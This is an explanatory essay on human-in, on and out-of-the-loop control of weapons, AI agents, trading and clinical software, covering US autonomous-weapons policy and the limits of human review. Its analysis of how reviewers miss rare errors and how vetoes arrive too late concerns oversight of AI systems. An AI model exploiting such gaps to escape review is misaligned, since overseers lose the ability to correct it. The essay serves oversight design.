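# Humans in, on and out of the loop: how well three labels describe control of weapons, AI agents, trading systems and clinical software

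## What the loop is, and the three places a person can have in it

People who write rules for automated systems often sort them by what a person has to do while the system is running. A person is in the loop if the system cannot complete an action until that person acts. A person is on the loop if the system acts by default while the person watches and can stop it or change what it does. People are out of the loop if nobody can intervene once the system has started. The terms probably come from engineering, and they now appear in military policy, debates about AI regulation and the marketing of software that makes decisions about people.

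### The control loop

A control loop is a repeating cycle of sensing the state of something, deciding what to do, acting, and observing the result, which feeds the next round. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heater on and measures again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result comes back to the controller. A toaster on a timer is an open loop because nothing in it checks the bread. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) write in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* that the word "loop" likely comes from this part of control theory. They also found the phrase "out of the loop" in a 1972 Goodyear Aerospace Corporation patent, which describes a computer directing aircraft in place of the human controller.

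The military version is the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed it in the early 1970s as a description of combat. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed. Boyd cared about contests, in which the side that completes the cycle faster can act while the other is still working out what happened. A thermostat has no opponent, so it matters little if a person takes a minute to approve a change in the heating. In a battle or a market full of other traders, opponents can act during that minute, which is a standing reason to take the person out of the cycle or leave them only to watch it.

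Loops can also be nested. Merat and colleagues describe driving as three loops: steering and braking, which run over milliseconds to seconds; maneuvers such as lane changes, over seconds to minutes; and choosing a route, over minutes to hours. When a car steers itself, the driver is out of the fastest loop but still chooses the destination. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on which loop is meant. An operator who has no chance of stopping a particular shot may still decide whether to switch the weapon on.

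### One program, three arrangements

Suppose a program keeps a company's shared drive from filling up. It measures the free space, picks out old files, deletes them and measures again.

If a program that deletes files shows an administrator the list and does nothing until the administrator clicks yes, the administrator is in the loop. If it posts the list and deletes the files ten minutes later unless the administrator cancels, the administrator is on the loop. If it runs at three in the morning and nobody can interrupt it, everyone is out of the loop.

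The program that asks for approval and the one that posts a notice might differ by a few lines of code, but if the administrator is on holiday, the first leaves the files alone and the second deletes them because nobody cancels. People can also have a great deal of influence over a machine they cannot interrupt. For the program that runs at night, a person still wrote the rule about which files count as old, and a person chose to start it.

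People on the loop can have very different amounts of control. The administrator can save every file if given ten minutes' notice, but only some of them if the stop button works only once deletion has begun. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on military uses of AI, says that people on the loop are not expected to intervene before errors occur when AI works too fast or on too much data for them to manage by hand. They may still be able to switch the automation off, or change its behavior, from an outer, slower loop.

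### Four kinds of system

The debate over the three positions has been most heated about weapons. An air-defense system tracks incoming missiles by radar, calculates which ones threaten the ship or base, and can fire interceptors. A missile may hit minutes after it is detected, or only seconds after if it is close or flying low. An operator typically sits at a console, with a commander within reach. Other military software only proposes targets, and people have from seconds to days to consider each one, depending on the pace of the operation.

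An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out many steps of a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A user might ask it to fix a software bug or book a trip. Each step takes seconds, but a whole task can take from minutes to many hours, and the user is often doing something else by the time it finishes. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on how people oversee such agents, describes the user's job as shifting from supervising an automated process to evaluating work that AI has produced. According to the paper, researchers know less about how the quality of that oversight changes during a session with no signs of trouble.

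Automated trading programs read prices and send, change or cancel orders by rules their owners set. The fastest react in microseconds, and reaction times of milliseconds are common. Traders and risk staff watch totals on screens, and exchange staff watch too, but nobody checks individual orders before they go out. A person needs seconds at best to notice that something is wrong and often minutes to find out what, and a fast program can send many thousands of orders in that time.

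Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific alerts, risk scores or recommendations, such as a warning that two drugs interact badly. The calculation takes seconds or less. A doctor or nurse is present, and usually nothing happens to the patient until one of them acts, seconds to hours later. In principle, this is the best supervised of the four systems, because a clinician is in the loop every time.

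### Two meanings of "out of the loop"

In defense writing, "out of the loop" means that no person has a role in the action once the weapon is running. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, use the same phrase for a person who is present and may have full authority to step in, but has lost track of what the machine is doing.

The definitions that Merat and colleagues propose for drivers depend on attention, whereas those used in defense depend on authority. A driver is in the loop when controlling the car and monitoring the situation, and on the loop when monitoring without controlling. A driver who isn't monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel.

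*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how people lose track of what an automated system is doing. It covers mainly process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's remaining work is mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

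Watching fails because attention lapses. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments indicating that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. If the computer weighs more variables than a person can, and faster, the operator also can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

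Taking over fails for other reasons. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator may overshoot and make the plant oscillate around its target. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge mentions operators of manual plants who came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time. Operators also take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual, and the automation may have been hiding the fault by correcting for it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that was gradually losing an engine. The crew did not realize this because the autopilot was compensating. When the compensation ended, the jet stalled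 and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the problem in a 1995 experiment, using the idea of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) report in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that Endsley and Kiris defined a person as out of the loop after losing one or more of these levels. The experiment linked full automation to a loss of situation awareness and to less responsive operators. Intermediate automation, which leaves the person part of the task, could offset the loss of awareness, according to the summary in *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese paper on flight decks. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that Endsley and Kiris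 were mainly concerned with an information loop, which keeps a person aware, as when someone asks a colleague to "keep me in the loop". A control loop also carries instructions back to the machine, and a person can have either loop without the other.

It is less clear than that result suggests how much intermediate automation helps. Kaber and Endsley had thirty university students clear colored boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the center, at ten levels of automation from fully manual to fully automatic. In some of the ten-minute trials, the automation cut out three times at random and left the student in manual control for a minute. In others, the screen froze and the students answered questions about what was going on. Students cleared the most boxes when the computer only helped carry out actions they had chosen, and fewer when it also helped work out the strategy. So the effect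 seems to depend on which part of the task is automated, as well as how much. But ten-minute trials are too short to test Bainbridge's half-hour claim, and clearing boxes is quite different from working in a control room. The National Academies reviewed the later research and concluded that intermediate levels improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

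Gouraud and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which non-pilots caught over 70% of engine faults when they checked by hand. When automation did the checking and they handled two other tasks, they became substantially worse at detecting its failures. Their detection did not drop when supervising the automation was their only task. This is a problem for the argument that automation is useful because it frees people to do other things, since those other things may be what draws their attention away.

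The consequences outside the laboratory have been severe. *Human control of AI systems* applies the term to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, operators were at the controls but could not work out what had caused the failure or how to resolve it.

A person who is alert and watching the right screen can also fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgment or other evidence should have led them to reject it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarizes a 2012 systematic review, which found that clinicians defer to automated advice even when it is wrong. The paper also predicts that when an AI system leaves out a finding, the clinician will not notice it independently. If so, having a clinician in the loop for every decision gives less protection than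 it appears to.

### Catastrophic errors, and when a person can act

Most errors by automated systems are tolerable. The file-clearing program deletes a draft that someone wanted, the person complains, and the administrator restores it. A catastrophic error does very large harm that either cannot be undone or grows faster than people can respond. A missile fired at an airliner is catastrophic because nobody can take it back. A faulty trading program may do little damage with any one order and still ruin its owner, because the losses mount while people are finding out what is wrong. Bainbridge didn't want to rely on the operator for failures that unfold within a few seconds. She argued that a process that can fail this quickly needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build it if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

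An intervention point is a moment at which a person, or a rule a person has set, can prevent, stop or undo an action. In order of time, they are:

| Intervention point | When it comes | In the file-clearing program |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-set limit | Before the system starts | The program has no permission to touch the payroll folder |
| Approval step | Before an action, which waits for it | The administrator clicks yes |
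| Veto | Before an action that will otherwise go ahead | The administrator cancels within the ten minutes |
| Halt, often by a kill switch | While the system is running | The administrator stops the deletion halfway |
| Review | Afterwards | Someone reads the log of deleted files the next morning |
| Reversal | Afterwards, if the action can be undone | The administrator restores the files from a backup |

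A kill switch is a control that halts a running system or cancels all its outstanding actions at once.

The three labels describe only the middle of this table. "In the loop" means there is an approval step, and "on the loop" means there is a veto or a halt. Pre-set limits and reversal have no label, though a system that nobody can interrupt may have strong versions of both. A program that runs unattended at night but moves old files to a holding folder for thirty days before erasing them is probably safer than one that erases them as soon as an administrator who has stopped reading the list approves.

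## How US defense policy defined the three positions

Military writers were already classifying weapons by whether humans were in, on or out of the loop when the United States adopted the first national policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. The policy does not use these labels, but officials, campaigners and journalists have used them to explain it ever since, and some have attributed to it a requirement it does not contain.

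### The Air Force's forecast of 2009

In May 2009 the United States Air Force (2009) published a "flight plan" for its unmanned aircraft up to 2047. The planners expected that by then technology would cut the time for a complete observe, orient, decide, act (OODA) loop to microseconds or nanoseconds. People would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", monitoring how the aircraft carried out certain decisions. Advances in AI would also let aircraft make combat decisions without necessarily needing human input.

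The planners attached conditions to this forecast. Political and military leaders would first have to settle whether a machine should make lethal decisions at all, in what circumstances and within what limits, and who would be responsible for its mistakes. Commanders would set the level of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops. The people monitoring the aircraft would still be able to instantly override it or change its level of autonomy.

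That last condition fits badly with the forecast, because nobody can override a decision in the microsecond a machine takes to make it. A person watching such an aircraft could at most call off the mission or forbid the next attack. So "on the loop" was ambiguous from early on. It can mean that a person can stop the action, or only that a person can stop the machine from repeating it.

### Two vocabularies in one week

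The Air Force's sentence about the loop reappeared in *Losing Humanity*, a report that Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published on November 19, 2012. The report called for a ban on "killer robots" before anyone built them. It sorted robotic weapons into three categories by how much people are involved in their actions, and presented these categories as already in common use.

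Two days later the Department of Defense issued its own policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, which uses different terms.

| Usual label | Human Rights Watch | Department of Defense, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Selects targets and delivers force only on a human command | Semi-autonomous: after activation, should engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected |
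| On the loop | Selects targets and delivers force while an operator oversees it and can override it | Human-supervised autonomous: its design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions |
| Out of the loop | Selects targets and delivers force with no human input or interaction | Autonomous: after activation, can select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator. Includes the human-supervised kind |

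Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* matched the terms in this way a few months later. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress, still does, although the terms match only roughly.

### Who selects the target

The Pentagon defines its terms by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, track them, determine when to fire and steer itself to the point of impact. It remains semi-autonomous as long as an operator selected the target or group of targets to attack.

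This category includes "fire and forget" missiles, even those that lock on to a target only after launch. The crew fires such a missile toward the area where the chosen target should be, and its seeker switches on during the flight to search for the target. The directive requires tactics and procedures that maximize the probability that the seeker will find only what the operator selected. The operator's selection can therefore rest on a judgment about what else is likely to be in the area.

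Under the Congressional Research Service's mapping, a missile that nobody can recall has a human in the loop. The ordinary meaning of "out of the loop" fits the missile equally well, because nobody can intervene after launch. The right label depends on whether it describes the launch or everything the missile does afterwards.

The 2012 text also left open how broad a "specific target group" could be. In its review, Human Rights Watch took semi-autonomous weapons to include those that engage *types* of targets selected by an operator. Under that reading, a weapon told by its operator to attack any tank of a certain model, wherever it found one, would still count as semi-autonomous. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's revised directive, resolved this by specifying that a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group but a model of tank is not.

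The Pentagon treats supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons, whereas the three labels make them look like a separate level. This difference explains some of the confusion over whether autonomous weapons exist. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, classes the Phalanx as an autonomous weapon. The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, and an operator can switch it to an automatic mode. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that "fully autonomous weapons" did not yet exist. It classed the Phalanx as automatic rather than autonomous because the gun carries out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting.

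The Pentagon's definition of a supervised weapon also requires that operators be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a stop button takes effect only after the weapon has hit an airliner, the operator is on the loop in the everyday sense, but the weapon does not meet the Pentagon's definition.

Human Rights Watch similarly counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a person is on the loop but the supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. It classifies the C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, as automatic rather than fully autonomous, but reports doubts about how well people can supervise it. It quotes the writer Peter W. Singer, who said that the C-RAM's operator has half a second to override it and that few operators are willing to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgment.

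The directive does not define "unacceptable", and Human Rights Watch did not specify how much supervision is enough. But by both accounts, a weapon needs more than the presence of a supervisor to count as supervised, and the label "on the loop" does not convey this.

### What needs special permission

The classification matters because it decides which weapons senior officials must review. In 2012 the Pentagon let three kinds of use go through ordinary procurement channels:

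- semi-autonomous weapons, with lethal or non-lethal force;
- human-supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles with people in them against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, provided that the weapons do not select humans as targets;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack.

Any other use needed approval from two undersecretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before the military fielded the weapon. These officials had to confirm, among other things, that the weapon would finish an engagement within the time its commander intended and, if it could not, would break off or ask an operator for input. They also had to see plans for realistic testing and a legal review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense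 could waive all of these requirements except the legal review.

The senior review may never have taken place. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The outlet gave two possible explanations. Either no proposed weapon had both enough autonomy and the potential to kill, or any that did had received a waiver. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic wrote after the 2023 revision that the review still appeared to be unused. It is hard to judge how strict the review is because there is no public case of a weapon passing or failing it.

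The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Garamone (2023) wrote in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article for the department's own news service, that the core of the directive had not changed. He attributed the update to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the new text did not radically change the policy, but considered the policy inadequate.

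Some of the smaller changes affect how much control people have. In 2012, the exemption for supervised weapons covered only the defense of places and vehicles with people in them. Since 2023, it has also covered the defense of drones and uncrewed vessels, and the use of networked weapons located elsewhere to defend staffed bases. The revised text also requires weapons to keep their engagements within an intended geographic area, as well as an intended time.

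The Department of Defense also removed the 2012 directive's requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be designed so that losing their communications link would not lead them to attack targets that no operator had selected. The removal probably matters less than it seems to, because a drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, and under the 2023 rules a weapon with such a mode needs the senior review unless another exemption applies.

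The 2023 waiver clause no longer makes an exception for the legal review, so on its face the deputy secretary can waive that too. But a separate paragraph still requires the military services to conduct legal reviews of the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons they acquire or modify, which makes the change hard to interpret.

The department changed "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised" and removed "human" from the definition of an autonomous weapon, which now refers only to "an operator". The glossary defines an operator as a person, so these changes mean little. The department's attitude to risk is clearer in its new definition of failure. Minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target.

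### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both versions require weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. Neither version defines "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 paper in which the US government called the word flexible because no fixed level of judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon.

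Judgment in this sense means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It does not require anyone to control it by hand. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the example of a person who assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, discusses several cases, including the Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun. An operator normally controls it directly and turns on the automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a person can track. In his view, people exercise judgment twice, when the commander authorizes the gun to protect the ship and when the operator decides to switch modes.

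In another case, a pilot launches an advanced missile where communications do not work. The missile turns on its seeker, uses a computer vision program to look for a target and attacks what it finds. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz thinks this also involves human judgment, because a commander authorized the use of force and an operator fired the missile. He compares it with existing radar-guided missiles and says the difference is a smarter seeker.

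Horowitz also imagines an uncrewed aircraft with orders to attack enemy bombers. After rigorous testing, it could launch missiles at bombers once it had identified them, and the commander who sent it would be accountable. An autonomous tank would be harder to justify because it could meet such a variety of targets and circumstances. He expects it would need a narrower mission and a lot of human oversight. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to reconcile with accountability on a "cleaner" battlefield.

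These cases help, but they don't make clear what would fail the test. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version explains what an appropriate level is. Human Rights Watch had already asked in 2013 whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would be enough. If an informed decision to deploy a tested weapon is always enough, the standard establishes who is responsible for an attack, and perhaps how much that person should have known beforehand, but it does little to ensure that anyone can stop an attack that is going wrong.

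Other parts of the directive address that problem more directly. Weapons must stay within the intended time and area, and end the engagement or request operator input if they cannot. Operators must get feedback on the weapon's state and have clear procedures for switching its functions off. Most of these requirements are pre-set limits or ways to halt a weapon, which do not depend on a person approving each shot.

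### The requirement that is not there

Neither version's rules or definitions contain the word "loop". Horowitz says that his office left it out on purpose. The Congressional Research Service says that the requirement for human judgment does not mean that a weapon operates with a human in the loop. US policy also does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

The opposite belief, that the directive required a human in the loop, appeared within months of the first version. In its 2013 review, Human Rights Watch credited the Pentagon with recognizing a "basic requirement" that a human being be in the loop for decisions to use lethal force. Its news release that April repeated that the directive required this "for now".

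Human Rights Watch had some grounds for its reading, because the 2012 rules required special approval for autonomous weapons to use lethal force, except for supervised weapons in local defense. The organization called this a moratorium with waivers, and its review described both the exception and the approval process. "In the loop" loosely summarized what the Pentagon allowed by default, but became misleading once people repeated it without the exceptions.

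People inside the military have made the same mistake. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, said that under department policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle" to authorize an attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls him "simply wrong". An unnamed Pentagon official made a similar claim in June 2026, three years after the policy was revised partly to clear up such misunderstandings. The official told the news outlet NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the department uses autonomous capabilities, according to its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

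Horowitz argues that this keeps happening because speakers switch between two senses of "in the loop." Someone always authorizes a military operation, approves the mission and sends the forces, so in the broad sense there is always a human in the loop. At the tactical level, where a particular weapon attacks a particular target, there may be nobody. This is the problem of nested loops again, and it can make an official's statement sound like a guarantee about individual shots.

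Horowitz thinks that the mistaken belief in a ban on autonomous weapons discourages military staff from developing weapons that the policy permits. It could also lead people who want tighter control to wrongly assume that a safeguard already exists. Horowitz suggests describing autonomous weapons in terms of human judgment and responsibility instead of "in", "on" and "out" of the loop.

Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz finds the phrase awkward even there, but accepts it because of the weapons' destructive power and the need to be clear about who decides.

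### The rival term at the United Nations

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". It has been promoted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that started in April 2013 with Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator. Governments have discussed the weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, first in informal meetings of experts and since 2017 in a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group has considered political declarations and proposals for regulation, but it works by consensus, so any state that objects can block a decision.

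The Congressional Research Service counts about thirty countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations that have called for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States does not support one. It argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. In November 2023 the State Department issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed a year later.

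"Judgment" and "control" differ partly in timing. A commander can exercise judgment before launch and then have no further influence, whereas "control" suggests that somebody can still change what happens. According to Horowitz, the US government has consistently opposed "meaningful human control" because it implies a level of supervision that many precision-guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones.

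If control means the power to intervene until impact, the standard rules out centuries-old weapons such as artillery, because nobody controls a shell after it leaves the barrel. But a shell cannot choose a different target. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon may know the type of thing it will attack without knowing which one, or what will be standing next to it. The comparison with older weapons does not resolve that problem, and the phrase "appropriate judgment" does not specify how much the commander needs to know.

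### The policy in 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth urged every part of the military, in a memorandum, to become "AI-first". On January 9 he also told the department to require vendors to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive forbids no type of autonomous weapon, and Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models. A vendor that accepted those terms could therefore hardly object if the department later approved an autonomous weapon and put the vendor's model in it.

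Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused. It was one of four companies that had won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The company was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies, except for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

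Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defense, but that frontier AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. He was objecting to the technology as it stood, not arguing that weapons must always have a human in the loop, so his objection could lapse as models improve. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the department was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

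"Fully autonomous" is not one of the directive's terms either. Under the Pentagon's definition of "autonomous", the phrase includes supervised guns that have defended ships for decades, whereas Human Rights Watch's meaning excludes weapons with effective supervision. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning and that the Pentagon's definitions need an update.

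The courts have so far ruled on other questions. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November.

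On June 5, while the litigation continued, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for AI systems that are "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition resembles "on the loop" but omits the Pentagon's condition that the correction come before unacceptable damage.

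The same memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend. The White House sees a supplier's ability to shut down such a system as a threat. The three labels don't capture this disagreement because they indicate whether a human can stop the machine, but not whom that human works for.

The new directive was due on September 3, and it is unclear whether the department met that deadline. By law, the secretary must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. Congress has also required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver under the directive.

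Some members of Congress want to put the rules into law so that a secretary could not simply rewrite them. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and spells out more of what it requires. Liang reports that systems would have to let operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or terminate, have a fail-safe that enables manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The bill would also write the senior review into law, set up a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

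Read literally, the requirement for a way to intervene is stricter than the directive and might rule out the missile in Horowitz's example. The Senate committee otherwise largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the department. Liang judged it uncertain whether the Senate text would pass Congress.

The Pentagon is reorganizing to use more of these systems. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to build unmanned forces quickly and cheaply. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders aim to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027. If each operator had more drones to supervise, Human Rights Watch's question about one person supervising a dozen weapons would be much less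 hypothetical.

### The labels in civilian guidance

Civilian bodies have adopted the labels and changed their meanings. In April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a voluntary code that preceded the EU's AI Act. The group defined "human-in-the-loop" as the ability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, which it said is often neither possible nor desirable. It defined "human-on-the-loop" as the ability to intervene while the system is being designed and to monitor it in operation. An engineer who helped design a lending program and now reads its monthly statistics would seem to meet the second definition, even without the power to stop any particular decision.

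The group replaced "out of the loop" with "human-in-command". A person in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decides whether, when and how to use it. This is close to what the Pentagon means by judgment over the use of force. So the European term "in command" might apply to a commander who releases a weapon that nobody can recall, even though the weapon is "out of the loop" in American usage.

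Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework*, first published in 2019 and revised in 2020, is closer to the military scheme. A person in the loop keeps full control, and the AI only recommends. A person "over the loop" monitors the system and can take over when something unexpected happens. With people out of the loop, the system acts and no one can override it.

Under the framework, an organization also places a decision on a grid according to how likely it is to harm someone and how severe the harm would be, then uses the result to decide how closely people should be involved. An online shop that recommends products can leave people out of the loop because a bad recommendation does little damage.

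This grid is more useful than a list of labels because it starts from what could go wrong, though its two axes leave out time. A trading program that could bankrupt its owner belongs in the row for severe harm, which points toward close human involvement, but no person can approve orders sent every few milliseconds.

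## When a person can prevent harm: time, error rates and shared failures

To prevent a harmful action, a person has to notice it, judge it correctly and stop it in time. At an approval step, the main risk is that the reviewer misses a harmful action, while someone with a veto can judge every action correctly and still be too late to stop one. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much protection to expect from each, though its assumptions turn out to be optimistic.

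### What an approval step lets through

Suppose a system proposes n actions, a share p of them are wrong, and a reviewer catches a share d of the wrong ones. Then n × p × (1 − d) errors get through.

As an illustration, let the system propose 10,000 actions, with one in a thousand wrong, and let the reviewer catch 60% of the errors. Then 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.4 = 4 errors get through. The reviewer will also stop some correct actions. If that happens 2% of the time, the result is:

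| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer approves it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong actions | 6 | 4 |
| 9,990 correct actions | about 200 | about 9,790 |

Only about one stop in 34 is justified. At 30 seconds per action, the review takes 83 hours, or two weeks of full-time work, which is about 14 hours for each error caught. The reading and the needless stops are well worth it if the errors are million-dollar payments to the wrong account, but clearly not if they are misnamed files. The reviewer will probably also come under pressure to stop fewer actions, because nearly all the stops are mistaken.

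If one of the ten errors would be catastrophic, and is as easy to spot as the others, it has a 40% chance of getting through. Raising the reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 80% would halve that risk. Making the system err half as often would do the same only if the reviewer still caught 60% of errors, but people get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer.

### Reviewers miss more when errors are rare

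The best evidence for this comes from visual search tasks, such as looking for a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

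At those rates, someone who checks 10,000 bags would miss 350 of 5,000 targets in the first case and 30 of 100 in the second. If the miss rate had stayed the same when targets became rarer, the screener would have missed only 7 of the 100.

Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists, US airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity can't explain all of these misses, since real targets may also be faint or deliberately hidden.

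People may miss rare targets for at least two reasons, and both could apply. After answering "nothing there" hundreds of times, they may start to give that answer before they have finished looking. Their minds may also wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) drew that conclusion after comparing 60 people's searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

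Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. Airports do something similar when they project fake weapons into X-ray images. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

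Reading an AI agent's proposed command is a different task from searching an image, so these percentages don't carry over directly, but people probably still miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. The illustrative error rate of one in a thousand is a tenth of the lowest target rate in Wolfe's experiment, so a catch rate of 60% looks optimistic.

A better use of the 83 hours may be to review fewer actions. If a rule could select 500 of the 10,000 actions that included nine of the ten errors, the reviewer could spend ten minutes on each action. Nearly 2% of the actions they reviewed would then be wrong, instead of 0.1%. But the tenth error would go through unread, and it might be the catastrophic one, because whoever writes the rule can only list the dangers they have thought of.

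### How much time a veto needs

A veto works only if a person can detect the problem, decide what to do and act before the harm occurs. Response times vary, and the slow ones matter most. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a common way to describe them. In this distribution, most responses take close to a typical time, but some take much longer.

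This illustration assumes that the median response time is 60 seconds and that the natural logarithm of response time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. About two-thirds of responses then take between 27 and 134 seconds. The chance that a stop arrives within t seconds is Φ(ln(t/60)/0.8), where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve.

| Time before the harm is done | Chance that the stop arrives first |
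|---|---|
| 10 seconds | about 1% |
| 20 seconds | about 8.5% |
| 60 seconds | 50% |
| 120 seconds | about 81% |
| 300 seconds | about 98% |

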